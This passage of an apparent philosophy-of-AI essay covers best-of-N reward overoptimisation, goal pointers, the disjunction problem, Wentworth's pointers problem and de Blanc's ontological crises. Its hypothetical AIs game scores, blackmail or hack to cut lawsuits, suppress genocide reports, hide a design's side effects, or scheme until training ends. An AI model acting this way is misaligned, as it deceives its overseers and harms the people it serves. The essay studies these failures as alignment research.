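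A few bits can still make a large practical difference. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if the true values of the options follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a shift of $K$ nats raises the average true value by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is $3.4\sigma$ for 5.9 nats. A perfect classifier choosing among 1,000 plans would gain about $3.2\sigma$, a safety improvement that few hospitals could expect to exceed.

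The classifier also explains the system's behaviour in an ordinary causal sense. If the hospital replaced it with one that estimates cost, the same language model would supply cheap plans. The reweighting argument shows that the inner score is only part of the explanation, but a goal realist can accept that, since people's choices also depend on which options occur to them.

### Why more search can make plans worse

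The factor of $N$ is a weak limit when $N$ is huge, and Belrose and Pope make a separate argument for that case. They expect the system to find adversarial examples, inputs that get extreme scores because they exploit the classifier's mistakes. The classifier has learned simple features that distinguish safe plans from risky ones in its training data, such as mentions of cleaning and checking, so the highest-scoring plan might tell staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. A plan to blackmail the directors or hack the server would score lower than one that replaced those steps with more cleaning.

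There is good evidence that this kind of failure happens. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that optimising too hard against a learned score eventually harms the true objective. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a very large $N$ brings in atypical outputs that the scorer misjudges, because it relies on spurious correlations and saw too few similar cases in training.

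Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out when more sampling starts to hurt. In hospital terms, suppose that the scores of good and bad plans follow two bell curves. Good plans score higher on average, by an amount $d$, but the scores of bad plans vary more, with a standard deviation that is larger by $s$. With few proposals the averages matter most, so the top plan is usually good. With many proposals only the extremes matter, and the best-scoring bad plan catches up with the best-scoring good one at roughly

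$$n^\star=e^{d^2/(2s^2)}.$$

If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations 0.3 apart, this happens at about 260 proposals. If the standard deviations are 0.2 apart, it takes about 270,000, and if they are equal it never happens. Yano and colleagues also used real reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more, which is the combination that makes this failure possible.

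The scorer's training data also limits the gain. If the scorer learned from $M$ comparisons between pairs of options, and a fraction $p$ of all options is relevant to the case at hand, Aouad and colleagues show that the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$. For 1,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 1 per cent, the limit is about $2.5\sigma$. Searching beyond about 60 proposals doesn't raise the guaranteed limit.

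Belrose and Pope are therefore right that a powerful search for high scores can fail to produce what the score is meant to measure. They also claim that the failures would look like endless cleaning and never like blackmail, but whether that is true depends on what the classifier takes as input.

### A planner that predicts consequences

The hospital's classifier scores the text of a plan. An agent whose goal points at lawsuits in its world model would instead score what it expects to happen when the staff carry out the plan. Mentioning cleaning forty times would not in itself raise the score. But blackmailing the directors into cancelling all surgery would score very well, because there would be few lawsuits over operations if nobody operated. Endless cleaning would score well for the same reason, unless patients sued over the treatment they didn't get. The endless cleaning plan would no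 longer be an adversarial example for this planner, since it would achieve the stated objective, though it would harm patients. Hacking the server to change the scores would still be pointless, just as taping up a photo is pointless for a robot whose goal is a clean room.

A more flexible search also avoids the limit on rare plans. Suppose the planner builds a plan in ten stages and keeps the best of 1,000 continuations at each. If promising starts get higher scores, the shifts add up to as much as 59 nats after only 10,000 proposals. Getting the same shift by choosing among complete plans would take more than $10^{26}$ of them. Selection in stages can multiply a plan's probability by up to $10^{30}$, rather than $10^3$, so the low probability of the language model proposing blackmail offers little protection.

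Belrose and Pope foresee this reply. They grant that a real inner optimiser wouldn't work by one round of random sampling, but they think it would be fundamentally similar, because any search uses an internal classifier's scores to select among internal computations. If a cleverer method adds its own biases, these would move the behaviour even further from what the score favours.

They have a point, because a world model is also learned, and a strong search can exploit its errors. But an agent that acts on a bad prediction can discover that it was wrong. If lawsuits arrive despite its plan, it can correct the prediction and try another way to reach the same goal, while the hospital's fixed classifier will keep recommending the same plan.

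This difference matters even to reductionists. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes a tradition in the philosophy of biology that defines goals entirely through behaviour. A system is goal-directed if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points and compensates for disturbances, as a falcon does when its prey changes course. The hospital planner hardly meets this standard, but an agent that keeps revising its plans to prevent lawsuits does. The hospital example is therefore good evidence that some systems with an inner score lack a matching goal, but weak evidence that all of them lack one.

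### The price of a goal slot

Even if a network could have a separate goal, training might not produce one. Belrose and Pope say a network usually performs better if developers train all of it for a task than if they assemble it from reusable modules. They draw on Beren Millidge's essay *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), which starts from a planner with three interchangeable parts: a world model, a planning procedure and a reward function. Changing the reward function gives the planner a new goal without changing the other two parts.

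This flexibility takes a lot of computation because the planner has to simulate the consequences of its options at every step. Many systems avoid this by learning directly which actions or situations tend to lead to reward. They act faster, but what they learned for one reward may be useless for another. A network that learns only from reward can also store less by ignoring facts that don't affect that reward, but it can't recover those facts if the goal changes. Keeping goals fully separate from the world model means storing information that only some other goal would need.

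Millidge's conclusion is weaker than Belrose and Pope's use of it suggests. The essay describes full separation as one end of a trade-off, with humans and deep networks somewhere along it. How far a very capable system would move towards separation depends on how steeply the required resources rise with generality, which the essay leaves open.

Carlsmith, whose report came out before Belrose and Pope's essay, gives a reason to expect AI systems to be quite flexible. People can reason about how to do a task they have never done before, and often do it decently on the first try. They must therefore have what Carlsmith calls a "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine", and an AI system that matched them across many tasks would need one too. A narrow system like AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, doesn't need one. It adapts well enough to win but is brittle in other ways. Developers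 want systems that can handle all sorts of tasks, so they have reason to build more general ones. Carlsmith agrees that these systems may be messy, but points out that humans are messy too and still seek power.

Training a network as a whole also doesn't rule out separate parts. Animals have hearts and livers, even though these organs didn't evolve separately before being combined.

A goal pointer needs much less separation than a slot does, since scattered habits can share a concept that the network already stores. The efficiency argument is still a problem for the pointer view when networks learn from reward alone, because their world model may contain only what the reward required, leaving no independent concept to point at. A language model, by contrast, learns about many things by predicting text before anyone trains it for a purpose, so it already has most of the knowledge that other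 goals would need.

### What is the frog snapping at?

A pointer gets its content from the concept it points at, so anyone who says that a network wants coins has to explain what makes its concept a concept of coins. Jerry Fodor raised the same difficulty about frogs in *Against Darwinism*. The small black dots that pass a frog are usually flies, so a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies. Natural selection therefore seems unable to favour the second frog over the first. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because nothing so far rules out that the signal that makes the frog snap means "fly or black dot".

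In causal theories, what a signal represents depends on what produces it. In the simplest version, it represents anything that triggers it, but then a frog that snaps at a lead pellet hasn't made a mistake. Fodor's remedy was asymmetric dependence, which Uslu, in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, treats as central to Fodor's theory of representation. A cow on a dark night may make someone think "horse", but only because horses make them think it. Horses would still do so if cows never did, so the thought is about horses. For the frog, this test seems to imply that the signal represents black dots rather than flies. Frogs would still snap at black pellets if flies turned white, but they would ignore flies if they stopped responding to black dots.

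According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that a representation's content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, where a system's function is usually whatever selection favoured it for doing. The system that uses the frog's signal fills the frog's stomach, which suggests that the signal means "fly" or perhaps "food". The system that produces the signal detects small, dark, moving things, which suggests "dot". Fodor objects that it isn't enough for fly-catching to be an adaptation, because it would have to be an adaptation *for* catching flies, which is the point in dispute. A defender can reply that only flies fed the frog's ancestors, and that dots mattered because they led to flies. This reply counts against "dot", but it doesn't settle whether the signal means "fly", "food" or "packet of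 protein".

The teleological approach also applies to networks, since gradient descent is a kind of selection. If trainers reward an agent for collecting coins, its concept would be about coins even if yellow buttons also trigger it. But this makes a concept's content depend on the network's history. Someone could in principle copy the weights into a second network by hand, and it would behave identically without having been trained. We can explain how a concept arose by what training selected it for, but this adds nothing to a prediction based on the weights.

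Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett, hold that a creature has a goal if the best interpretation of its behaviour includes that goal. On this view, if "fly" and "dot" predict every snap the frog makes equally well, there is no further fact about which is correct. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar view by examining a proposed measure of goals. Under this measure, a mouse is directed at cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is trying to get cheese" predicts its moves. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good, so the measure can't distinguish searching from aimless wandering. They conclude that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They think the same is true of tests that look inside a network, because researchers must first decide which goals to look for.

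| Theory | What fixes the content | The frog | An agent that also collects yellow buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (asymmetric dependence) | The cause that the other causes depend on | Dot | Probably "yellow disc" |
| Teleological | What selection favoured the system for | Fly, food or dot, depending on the system | Coin, if training selected it for getting coins |
| Interpretationist | Whatever best predicts behaviour | Fly or dot, until some behaviour separates them | "Yellow disc", unless the buttons are mistakes |

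Philosophers haven't settled on any of these theories. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes a conversation with three philosophers connected to Rutgers University, who said it was accepted wisdom that nobody had solved the disjunction problem. The post's author thought the theories had made important progress.

### Separating flies from dots

An experimenter can release white flies and black pellets, a combination the frog's usual surroundings don't provide. A frog that snaps at the pellets and ignores the flies is not simply responding to flies. Trainers can run the same kind of test on a network, and can also reward the right response. Langosco and colleagues' agent ran to the right of its video game level instead of seeking the coin. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that moving the coin in about two per cent of training levels was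 enough to correct this. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those training levels, but in tests the agent appeared to have learned the intended one.

Such a test separates two stimuli, but it can leave the goal unclear. A frog that snaps at a pellet may want black dots, or it may want flies and mistake the pellet for one. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to change what the frog believes. If the frog learned that the pellets were lead and then lost interest, that would suggest it had wanted flies or food. Real frogs may not have beliefs rich enough for this test, but an agent with a world model might. Researchers could give the agent evidence that a yellow disc is a button, without changing how the disc looks, and see whether the agent still goes to collect it.

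Tugby collects cases that make even these tests hard to interpret. A cat crouching at a mousehole seems to have a mouse as its goal, because it would chase one if it appeared. But it would also go for a bowl of cream. And if its owner offered salmon just as the mouse came out, the cat would ignore the mouse, although it had been waiting for one until then. In that case, the test would remove the goal it was meant to detect. The philosopher David Lewis suggested handling such cases for properties like fragility by asking what would happen if the object's relevant internal properties stayed the same. Researchers can freeze a network's weights, but a new input still changes its activations, and perhaps also what the network is pursuing at that moment.

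Some theorists avoid these puzzles by saying that an internal representation fixes the goal, whether or not the system ever reaches it. This is close to the pointer view. Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems don't literally represent anything. That is a fair point about thermostats but a weaker one about networks with world models. Fodor's question about what a representation means still applies to those networks.

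No finite set of tests can fully answer that question. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Each test can rule out some descriptions, but researchers can always add another condition that no test has varied. If two descriptions agree in every possible situation, no experiment could distinguish them.

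Belrose and Pope think this leftover vagueness is harmless. Following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, they say Fodor wrongly assumed that the frog has a perfectly precise inner goal for selection to get right. Evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This argument works for differences that will never matter, such as whether the frog would accept a perfect mechanical fly that nobody will ever build. But a goal can be vague about mechanical flies and still distinguish coins from reward. The argument works less well there, because wanting coins and wanting reward could lead to different behavior as soon as the agent gains access to the reward program.

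They also argue that behaviour is more fundamental than goals because an agent's goal can't change without changing how it would behave in some possible situation. They concede that this isn't conclusive, since a reductionist could identify goals directly with brain states. The argument offers limited reassurance about scheming, because the situation where the behaviour differs may never come up in training, and a schemer would behave well until it did.

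### A slot or a pointer?

The cost argument and the resulting doubts about counting goals apply mainly to goals held in a clean slot. If a goal instead consists of many habits that share a concept, there is no slot where one goal could be swapped for any other while everything else stays fixed. Huemer's principle then doesn't justify treating each goal as equally likely. There is also less support for the idea that a schemer's goal crystallises. Carlsmith notes in *The goal guarding hypothesis*, another part of his report, that this idea makes most sense if the goal is quite separate from the machinery that pursues it. Scattered habits could still point at a learned concept.

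Adversarial examples and the disjunction problem affect every version of the pointer view, however many links lead to the concept and however they are arranged. An agent that searches hard enough may find something that fits its coin concept without being a coin, and its goal can be no more definite than that concept. The pointer view can still be defended against both objections if it is limited to the claims that the network uses a learned concept to choose its actions and that changing this concept would change what the network pursues. It can't also include the claim that the concept picks out exactly one kind of thing in the world.

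## Caring about ghosts: what a latent variable refers to

A concept can also refer to nothing. Someone who believes in ghosts may want them to be happy, and wouldn't settle for thinking that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what would satisfy this wish. John Wentworth (2020) used this example in *The Pointers Problem* to describe a difficulty for any AI system meant to act on human values. People care about things that their world models represent, such as friends, forests and perhaps ghosts, and they want those things to go well in the world. To help them, an AI has to work out what the latent variables in their models correspond to in the world or in its own world model, and what "correspond" means. This is the pointers problem, which Wentworth considered the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

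### What the agent cares about

To represent a human, Wentworth uses an idealised Bayesian agent, one that assigns probabilities and updates them on evidence. Its world model is a causal graph over variables $X$, with arrows running from causes to effects. It chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$E[u(X)\mid do(A=a)],$$

where $do$ means that the agent sets the action itself and works out the effects. This is the cleaning robot's objective $E[U(Z)\mid a]$ with explicit causes. Most of the variables, such as trees, cars and other people, are latent. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

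The agent's utility depends on the true values of these variables. Its expected utility is only an estimate, and it may never find out how good the estimate was. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life. Or they may pay to have their name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If somebody removed the plaque just before launch, the customer would not get what they wanted, even though they would never know.

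One commenter under the post rejected this premise, arguing that people care whether a friend is really happy because people tend to discover when their beliefs are false, and it would hurt to learn later that the friend had been miserable for a year. On this view, people value their own present and future estimates. This could explain the friend example but not the plaque, where nobody expects to learn the truth.

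The agent can also value things it never thinks about. Its world model is too small to hold an entry for every person alive, but it can hold a rule for generating entries as they are needed, much as a short program can define an endless list. It doesn't need to calculate its total utility to make a choice either. If $u(X)=\sum_i f(X_i)$ and a decision affects only $X_3$, then for any two actions $a$ and $b$

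$$E[u\mid do(a)]-E[u\mid do(b)]=E[f(X_3)\mid do(a)]-E[f(X_3)\mid do(b)],$$

because all the other terms cancel. Wentworth values the happiness of a random person in Mumbai, but never has to estimate it, since nothing he does affects that person in a way he could predict.

This leaves two intuitions that are hard to reconcile. People had values before anyone knew about quantum fields, so the inputs to their values can't be a complete physical description of the world. Yet they value the actual state of the world, not their picture of it. For some concepts, these intuitions are fairly easy to reconcile. Trees form a pattern that recurs across the Earth, so you can learn something about other trees by studying one, and even an alien with a very different world model could discover this. Ghosts and perpetual motion machines probably don't match any such pattern.

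### Four failures

Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks which world they prefer. In some of these worlds, there is a genocide in a distant country. Nobody can inspect a whole world, so the person judges by the pictures, and mass graves appear in the pictures mostly when a news report has covered them.

| World | Value to the person | Value judged from the pictures |
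|---|---|---|
| No genocide | 1 | 1 |
| Genocide, reported in the news | 0 | 0 |
| Genocide, kept out of the news | 0 | 1 |

An AI that learns the last column will treat preventing a genocide and suppressing the reports as equally good, and do whichever is easier. Its objective is the person's estimate of $u$ rather than $u$ itself. The robot that tapes a photo over its camera has a similar objective, based on camera images instead of a person's judgement. Wentworth adds that this diagnosis assumes the quantity being estimated has a true value. That is a safe assumption about genocide, but not about the happiness of ghosts.

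The AI could instead describe the actions it might take and ask the person to rank those. Someone who knew that an action included censorship could then reject it. But the person now has to predict what each action will lead to, which takes enough processing power and an accurate world model. The model also has to be able to represent the action. A premodern thinker asked to approve a plan for genetic engineering would have had no variables for it. The AI is using the right quantity, the person's expected utility given its action, but the person can't calculate it well. It is even unclear what calculating it well would mean, because we usually judge a model by how well it predicts observations, and here it needs the right values for latent variables, some of which may not correspond to anything.

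A third approach is to infer values from behaviour. Take an agent with utility

$$u=f(X_1)+c\,g(X_2),$$

where its actions influence $X_1$ but not $X_2$, the happiness of people it will never meet. The term with $c$ is the same for every action, so the agent behaves identically whether it cares about these people ($c=1$), is indifferent to them ($c=0$) or wishes them harm ($c=-1$). The step from choices to values fails here even though the agent is perfectly rational.

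A commenter suggested looking at small efforts, such as donations and votes. Wentworth replied that we can infer little from an agent's choices, even about its preferences among people it can affect. Someone who gives a dollar to one of $n$ people shows that they prefer that recipient to each of the others, but not by how much or how they would rank the rest. The method also requires a list of the beings whose happiness counts, and "a being whose happiness counts" is another latent variable in someone's model.

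A further exchange under the post led to a more general result. For any utility over latent variables, we can define a new one over observations $o$ and actions alone, $v(o,a)=E[u(X)\mid o,do(a)]$. Averaging it over what the agent expects to observe gives back the original objective:

$$\sum_o P(o\mid do(a))\,v(o,a)=E[u(X)\mid do(a)].$$

An agent that maximises $v$ therefore makes all the same choices as one that maximises $u$, so we cannot tell from an agent's behaviour which of the two it cares about. This equivalence can fail if the agent's world model changes, because $v$ has the present model built into it. If an experimenter could edit the model so that the same observations supported a different conclusion about $X$, an agent that cared about $X$ would revise how it valued those observations, while an agent that cared about $v$ would not.

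The last failure comes from errors in the human's own model. Jacob Steinhardt had warned that if an AI treats a person's values as a latent variable in a flawed model, it may infer the wrong values. Wentworth thinks the problem is more basic, because the inputs to those values are latent variables in the human's model, which the AI's designers can't choose. If the AI adopts that model, it will make bad predictions, but a better model may not define the variables the human cares about, which would leave the AI with nothing to put into $u$. Better questions and faster computers would ease the problems with pictures and rankings, but they wouldn't remove this one.

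### Existing, being identified and being pursued

One commenter argued that an advanced AI would understand English very well, so people could find the matching variables in its world model by describing their concepts in sentences. Wentworth answered with the example of an AI trained to maximise how often a person presses a button. The person promises to press it if the AI designs a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still provide a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

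The commenter regarded this as a separate problem about motivation. You and an alien could discuss human happiness until you both meant the same thing by it, and the alien might still not care whether humans are happy. It would be odd to attribute that indifference to the same problem as a child's belief in ghosts. Wentworth replied that whether a matching structure exists is only part of the pointers problem. Even if the AI has the right concept somewhere, people still have to specify it well enough to use it in a command, in rewarded examples or in a direct change to the AI's internals. Wentworth doesn't count getting the AI to follow the specification as part of the pointers problem.

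| Case | Does a matching structure exist? | Can people identify it? | Does the AI pursue it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The happiness of ghosts | Probably not | – | – |
| A human concept somewhere among an AI's many variables | Yes | Not yet | Not yet |
| The alien's concept of human happiness | Yes | Yes | No |

Much of the disagreement was about terminology, but the distinctions matter for goal pointers because they are easy to confuse with the pointers problem. A goal pointer links a concept to what a network pursues, while the pointers problem is about what the concept corresponds to in the world. A network could have a working goal pointer to a concept that corresponds to nothing.

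Some years later, another commenter thought that language models had largely solved the problem. If someone asks a robot controlled by GPT-4 to pass the butter, it passes the butter on the table rather than looking for other butter. This is good evidence that these models have a concept of butter close to ours and that an English sentence can pick it out. It is weaker evidence about what they pursue, since the AI with the button would also pass the butter.

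### When the concept is only a convenience

Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separated several problems that readers had conflated. People can't evaluate whole worlds, so an AI that searches for worlds they would approve of will find some that merely look good. Designers can't write human values out in full, so they need a short specification that leads an AI to learn the rest. Behaviour is compatible with too many values, and Stuart Armstrong had shown that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, since it is still easy to infer the exact opposite of what someone wants. An AI that is unsure what people value may also have a reason to make their values easier to satisfy. Demski thinks Wentworth's post is mostly about a different problem, the mismatch between two ontologies.

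Demski's example of this mismatch is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that explains a set of symptoms, but many psychologists think the symptoms reinforce each other, with no further condition behind them. For five symptoms, a model that links every pair needs ten connections, while a model with one latent variable needs only five. The simpler model may be more convenient, but it treats depression as an extra fact, which could in principle change while the symptoms stayed the same. Someone who wants to eliminate depression may therefore care about a variable that their mind uses only because it makes prediction easier.

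Suppose people couldn't understand the detailed account, but an AI used it and had no variable for depression. The AI should be able to treat the symptoms better than people can. It shouldn't try to convince people that depression has been cured, and it shouldn't fall back on their cruder model and treat the symptoms less well. Wentworth looks for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one.

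Demski prefers to start from the point of view of the people who need help. They can come to believe that someone else judges depression better than they do, such as a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel prize for a new theory of it. So an AI should use models which, "according to human beliefs, track the things we care about well". Its estimates have to match the true level of depression, as people conceive of it, rather than people's own estimates, which the AI could make match by fooling them. Wentworth agreed in a comment that any solution would need something like this at some level.

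Demski and Wentworth disagreed about how much a translation could achieve. Demski had argued in a comment on the original post that an AI should adopt a person's standards of belief as well as their values, since someone who doesn't trust the AI's beliefs has no reason to trust its plans. Demski also doubted that there was a general method for finding correspondences between models. Wentworth thought there probably was, as long as the method could report an error when it found no match, but he conceded that there was no obviously correct way to proceed after that.

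Ghosts are the clearest case of such an error, but several readers objected that "If ghosts exist, I want them to be happy" makes sense whether or not there are any, and that if there are none, the AI has nothing to do. Demski accepts this and changes the example to a society in which almost everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and justifies honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives by saying that the ghosts want it. This is still manageable if people's beliefs already determine how they would change their minds on learning the truth, so Demski adds that they wouldn't trust their own reaction. They might keep their morals and drop the explanation, or give up everything they had explained by ghosts and be left with pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out what they would have valued if they had never believed in ghosts. They would want help thinking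 this through, and an AI that simply predicted their reaction wouldn't provide it.

A commenter doubted that many minds are like this. Most people have many separate motives, few of which depend on ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in them would go on protecting their family as before. That seems right about most people, but it is less reassuring for an agent with a single goal that points to a single concept. Another commenter thought a small example was enough. If someone lights incense for ghosts and there aren't any, something else must explain the habit, perhaps conformity or a liking for incense, and what the AI should do depends on which explanation is right.

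### Criticisms, and Wentworth's later view

A later reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* called the question important but not very new. Peter de Blanc had already described a similar problem for a single agent that changes its own ontology. The reviewer mainly criticized Wentworth for giving the human a fixed world model, whereas real people learn. A learner starts with many hypotheses, so its utility has to make sense under all of them.

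The review proposes giving the agent one coarse, loosely specified model with states $S_{ont}$, and defining a reward $r$ on those states. Each detailed hypothesis has its own states $S$ and a map $\iota:S\to S_{ont}$, so the reward for a detailed state $s$ is $r(\iota(s))$. For example, the coarse model might distinguish only between healthy and ill. One hypothesis might describe illness in terms of viruses and another in terms of bad air, but each one's map would determine which of its states count as ill. The agent can then care about health without first knowing the right theory of disease.

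This solves the problem for concepts that every serious hypothesis can accommodate, but the coarse model never changes. If it contains ghosts, every hypothesis the agent considers must contain something that maps to them. The agent might end up with a harmless stand-in for ghosts, but it could never conclude that its coarse model was wrong.

Another critic denied that humans have one true set of values for an AI to find. Different models of a person will attribute different values to them, the critic argued, just as no single fraction is the correct one for $\pi$. The number 3 is easy to remember, 22/7 is closer and 355/113 is closer still, so the best choice depends on the purpose. Wentworth replied with the example of a robot whose programmer hard-coded its utility function. Someone who studied only the robot's circuits might attribute other goals to it, yet the programmer's phrase "the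 utility function I hard-coded" still refers to one definite thing. The reply works for that robot because somebody wrote the function down. Nobody has done so for a human or a trained network, so a goal reductionist could accept everything about the robot and still agree with the critic.

Wentworth returned to the question in *What Is The Alignment Problem?* (2025), which starts from the idea that a goal makes sense only if certain patterns hold in the world. For example, a farmer wants a new hen to be third in the pecking order. If the hens peck each other in circles, there is no third place. The farmer can then try to create a pecking order, or go back to the reason for wanting the hen to be third. Going back to the reason would also work for someone who wanted happy ghosts for the sake of something else. It wouldn't help Demski's ancestor-worshippers, whose other reasons all lead back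 to the ghosts.

In the comments on that post, Wentworth said the biggest piece it left out was what it means for two goals to be "aligned" when they belong to different ontologies. He also described people's values as a latent variable. On this view, the mind contains only an estimate of what it values, and the environment may contain no true value for the estimate to match. So the question from 2020 is still open in his own account, and it now covers the utility function as well as its inputs.

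In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth aims to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read a network's internal concepts, find a good target among them and redirect the network's search towards it. An earlier version of the plan considered a shortcut, in which networks develop roughly human concepts by themselves and ordinary reward training is enough to make them pursue the right ones. Wentworth gave this about a 10 per cent chance of working, although he expected networks to develop the concepts. One critic, however, thinks many concepts tied to human values won't come naturally to an AI.

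### When the agent is the network

A network with a goal of the form $U(Z)$ is in the same position as Wentworth's human, because its goal is defined over its own latent variables. Suppose a language model's goal points at its grader's approval. During training, the model may have predicted its scores well by modeling them as coming from a single grader with steady tastes. If the scores really came from a changing staff and several automatic checks, "the grader's approval" would resemble depression in Demski's example, a useful summary that doesn't correspond to any single thing. The difference would matter only once the staff and the checks disagreed, because the goal might then not determine which of them the model should satisfy.

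The counterpart of the people one never meets is a variable $X_2$ that the network's actions in training never affect. The term $c\,g(X_2)$ makes no difference to the network's behaviour or score, so gradient descent on the score doesn't directly favour any value of $c$. The network could finish training with strong preferences about things it had never been able to influence, and its behaviour would give the developers no evidence of them. Demski makes the related point in the comments that feedback on a system's outputs can't distinguish a model that has learned the intended concept from one that has learned to predict the feedback.

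But some of the problem disappears when the network is the agent. Wentworth's AI has to find a human's variables from the outside, whereas a goal pointer already connects the network's concept to its actions. The connection works even if neither the network nor anyone else can identify what the concept refers to. Researchers who want to know the network's goal still have to work from the outside, but they can read and edit the network's weights, whereas Wentworth's AI had no direct access to the human's model. They could therefore attempt the experiment that separates $u$ from $v$.

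When a network's own world model improves, its old concept and its new knowledge belong to the same system, so there is also no longer a second party whose wishes decide whether a translation is correct. Jozdien (2024), in *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, imagines a case with two parties, in which someone answers an eighteenth-century altruist who asks about the souls of animals. The person answering can keep translating the real answers into talk of souls, or steer the questions towards things that exist, and the altruist could in principle object to either. In the network's case, nobody is entitled to call the result a mistranslation unless the network cares what its later self will pursue. It could then apply Demski's test to itself by checking whether it trusts the later model to keep track of what it cares about now.

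Wentworth's agent also has a single explicit utility function. If the habits of a messy network relied on a shared concept, and that concept turned out to cover two different things, some habits might follow one and some the other.

Today's language models may have a stranger target. According to *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026), they learn whatever human values they have by pointing at a persona, a character based largely on some kind of person but not necessarily matching anyone who has ever lived. The persona has fairly definite opinions on subjects people have written about, but the post asks what a virtuous character from 2026 would think about matters that no human yet has concepts for, using invented words for them. The training text doesn't settle the answer, so it would depend on how later training extends the persona, and the post expresses doubt that this would match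 how people would choose to develop their own values. A commenter expected the character's motives to survive mostly intact, since training would already have instilled them by then.

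## The corridor that proves longer: translating a goal into a new model

The reviewer who wanted to map each detailed theory of disease onto a coarse model of health assumed the maps were available. De Blanc (2011) had tried to compute a map between models in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, nine years before Wentworth's post.

The paper is about what happens to a goal after an ontological shift, a change in the world model that replaces, splits, merges or drops the concepts the goal refers to. If the goal has no clear meaning in the new model, the agent faces an ontological crisis and can't plan until the crisis is resolved. De Blanc imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the motion of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics,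 atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all.

An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal were about its sensory input, which stays the same when its theories change, but de Blanc rejects this because the agent may manipulate the input. The goal must therefore be translated, and he tries a method on a case small enough to check by eye. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The obvious translation of its goal is to stand at the new right end.

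### Two models and a map

De Blanc uses finite-state models, in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a state that depends, perhaps randomly, on the action and the previous state. The new state produces an observation. Each action $x$ has a matrix $T^x$, whose column $j$ gives the probabilities of moving from state $j$ to each state. Another matrix, $A$, gives the probability of each observation in each state.

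In the corridor, the states are squares and the actions are a step left and a step right. A step into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The old model has four squares, so it has $4\times4$ matrices $T_0^x$ and a $3\times4$ matrix $A_0$. The new model has five squares, so it has $5\times5$ matrices $T_1^x$ and a $3\times5$ matrix $A_1$.

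The goal is a utility function $U$ on the old squares. To apply it to the new ones, de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old states. The map is stochastic, which means that it gives each new square $j$ a probability $\phi_{ij}$ of counting as old square $i$. The translated utility is

$$(U\circ\phi)(j)=\sum_i U(i)\,\phi_{ij},$$

an average over the old squares that the new one resembles.

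De Blanc wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the squares makes no difference. If the models have nearly the same structure, $\phi$ should be nearly a one-to-one match. To make this precise he adds a map in the other direction, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it may not be a true inverse, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. The agent could predict a step in the five-square corridor by translating its position into the old model, taking the step there and translating the result back. So $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$. The models should also predict the same sensations, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$. With the same demands in the opposite direction, the quantity to minimise is

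$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

Here $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns. It is zero when the columns agree and infinite when the approximation rules out something that can happen. (The sensor terms follow the wording of the paper, because its printed formula multiplies matrices whose sizes don't fit.)

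A hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements, found several local optima. The best of ten runs gave these values of $\phi_{ij}$:

| New square $j$ | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

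The new end squares and the squares next to them match their old counterparts, and the new middle square counts as about half of each old inner square. The translated goal gives each new square a weighted average of the old utilities, using the weights in that square's row.

| Goal | Utility of the four old squares | Utility of the five new squares |
|---|---|---|
| Right end | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
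| Second square from the left | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0) |
| Anywhere between the ends | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0) |
| As far right as possible | (0, 1, 2, 3) | (0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3) |

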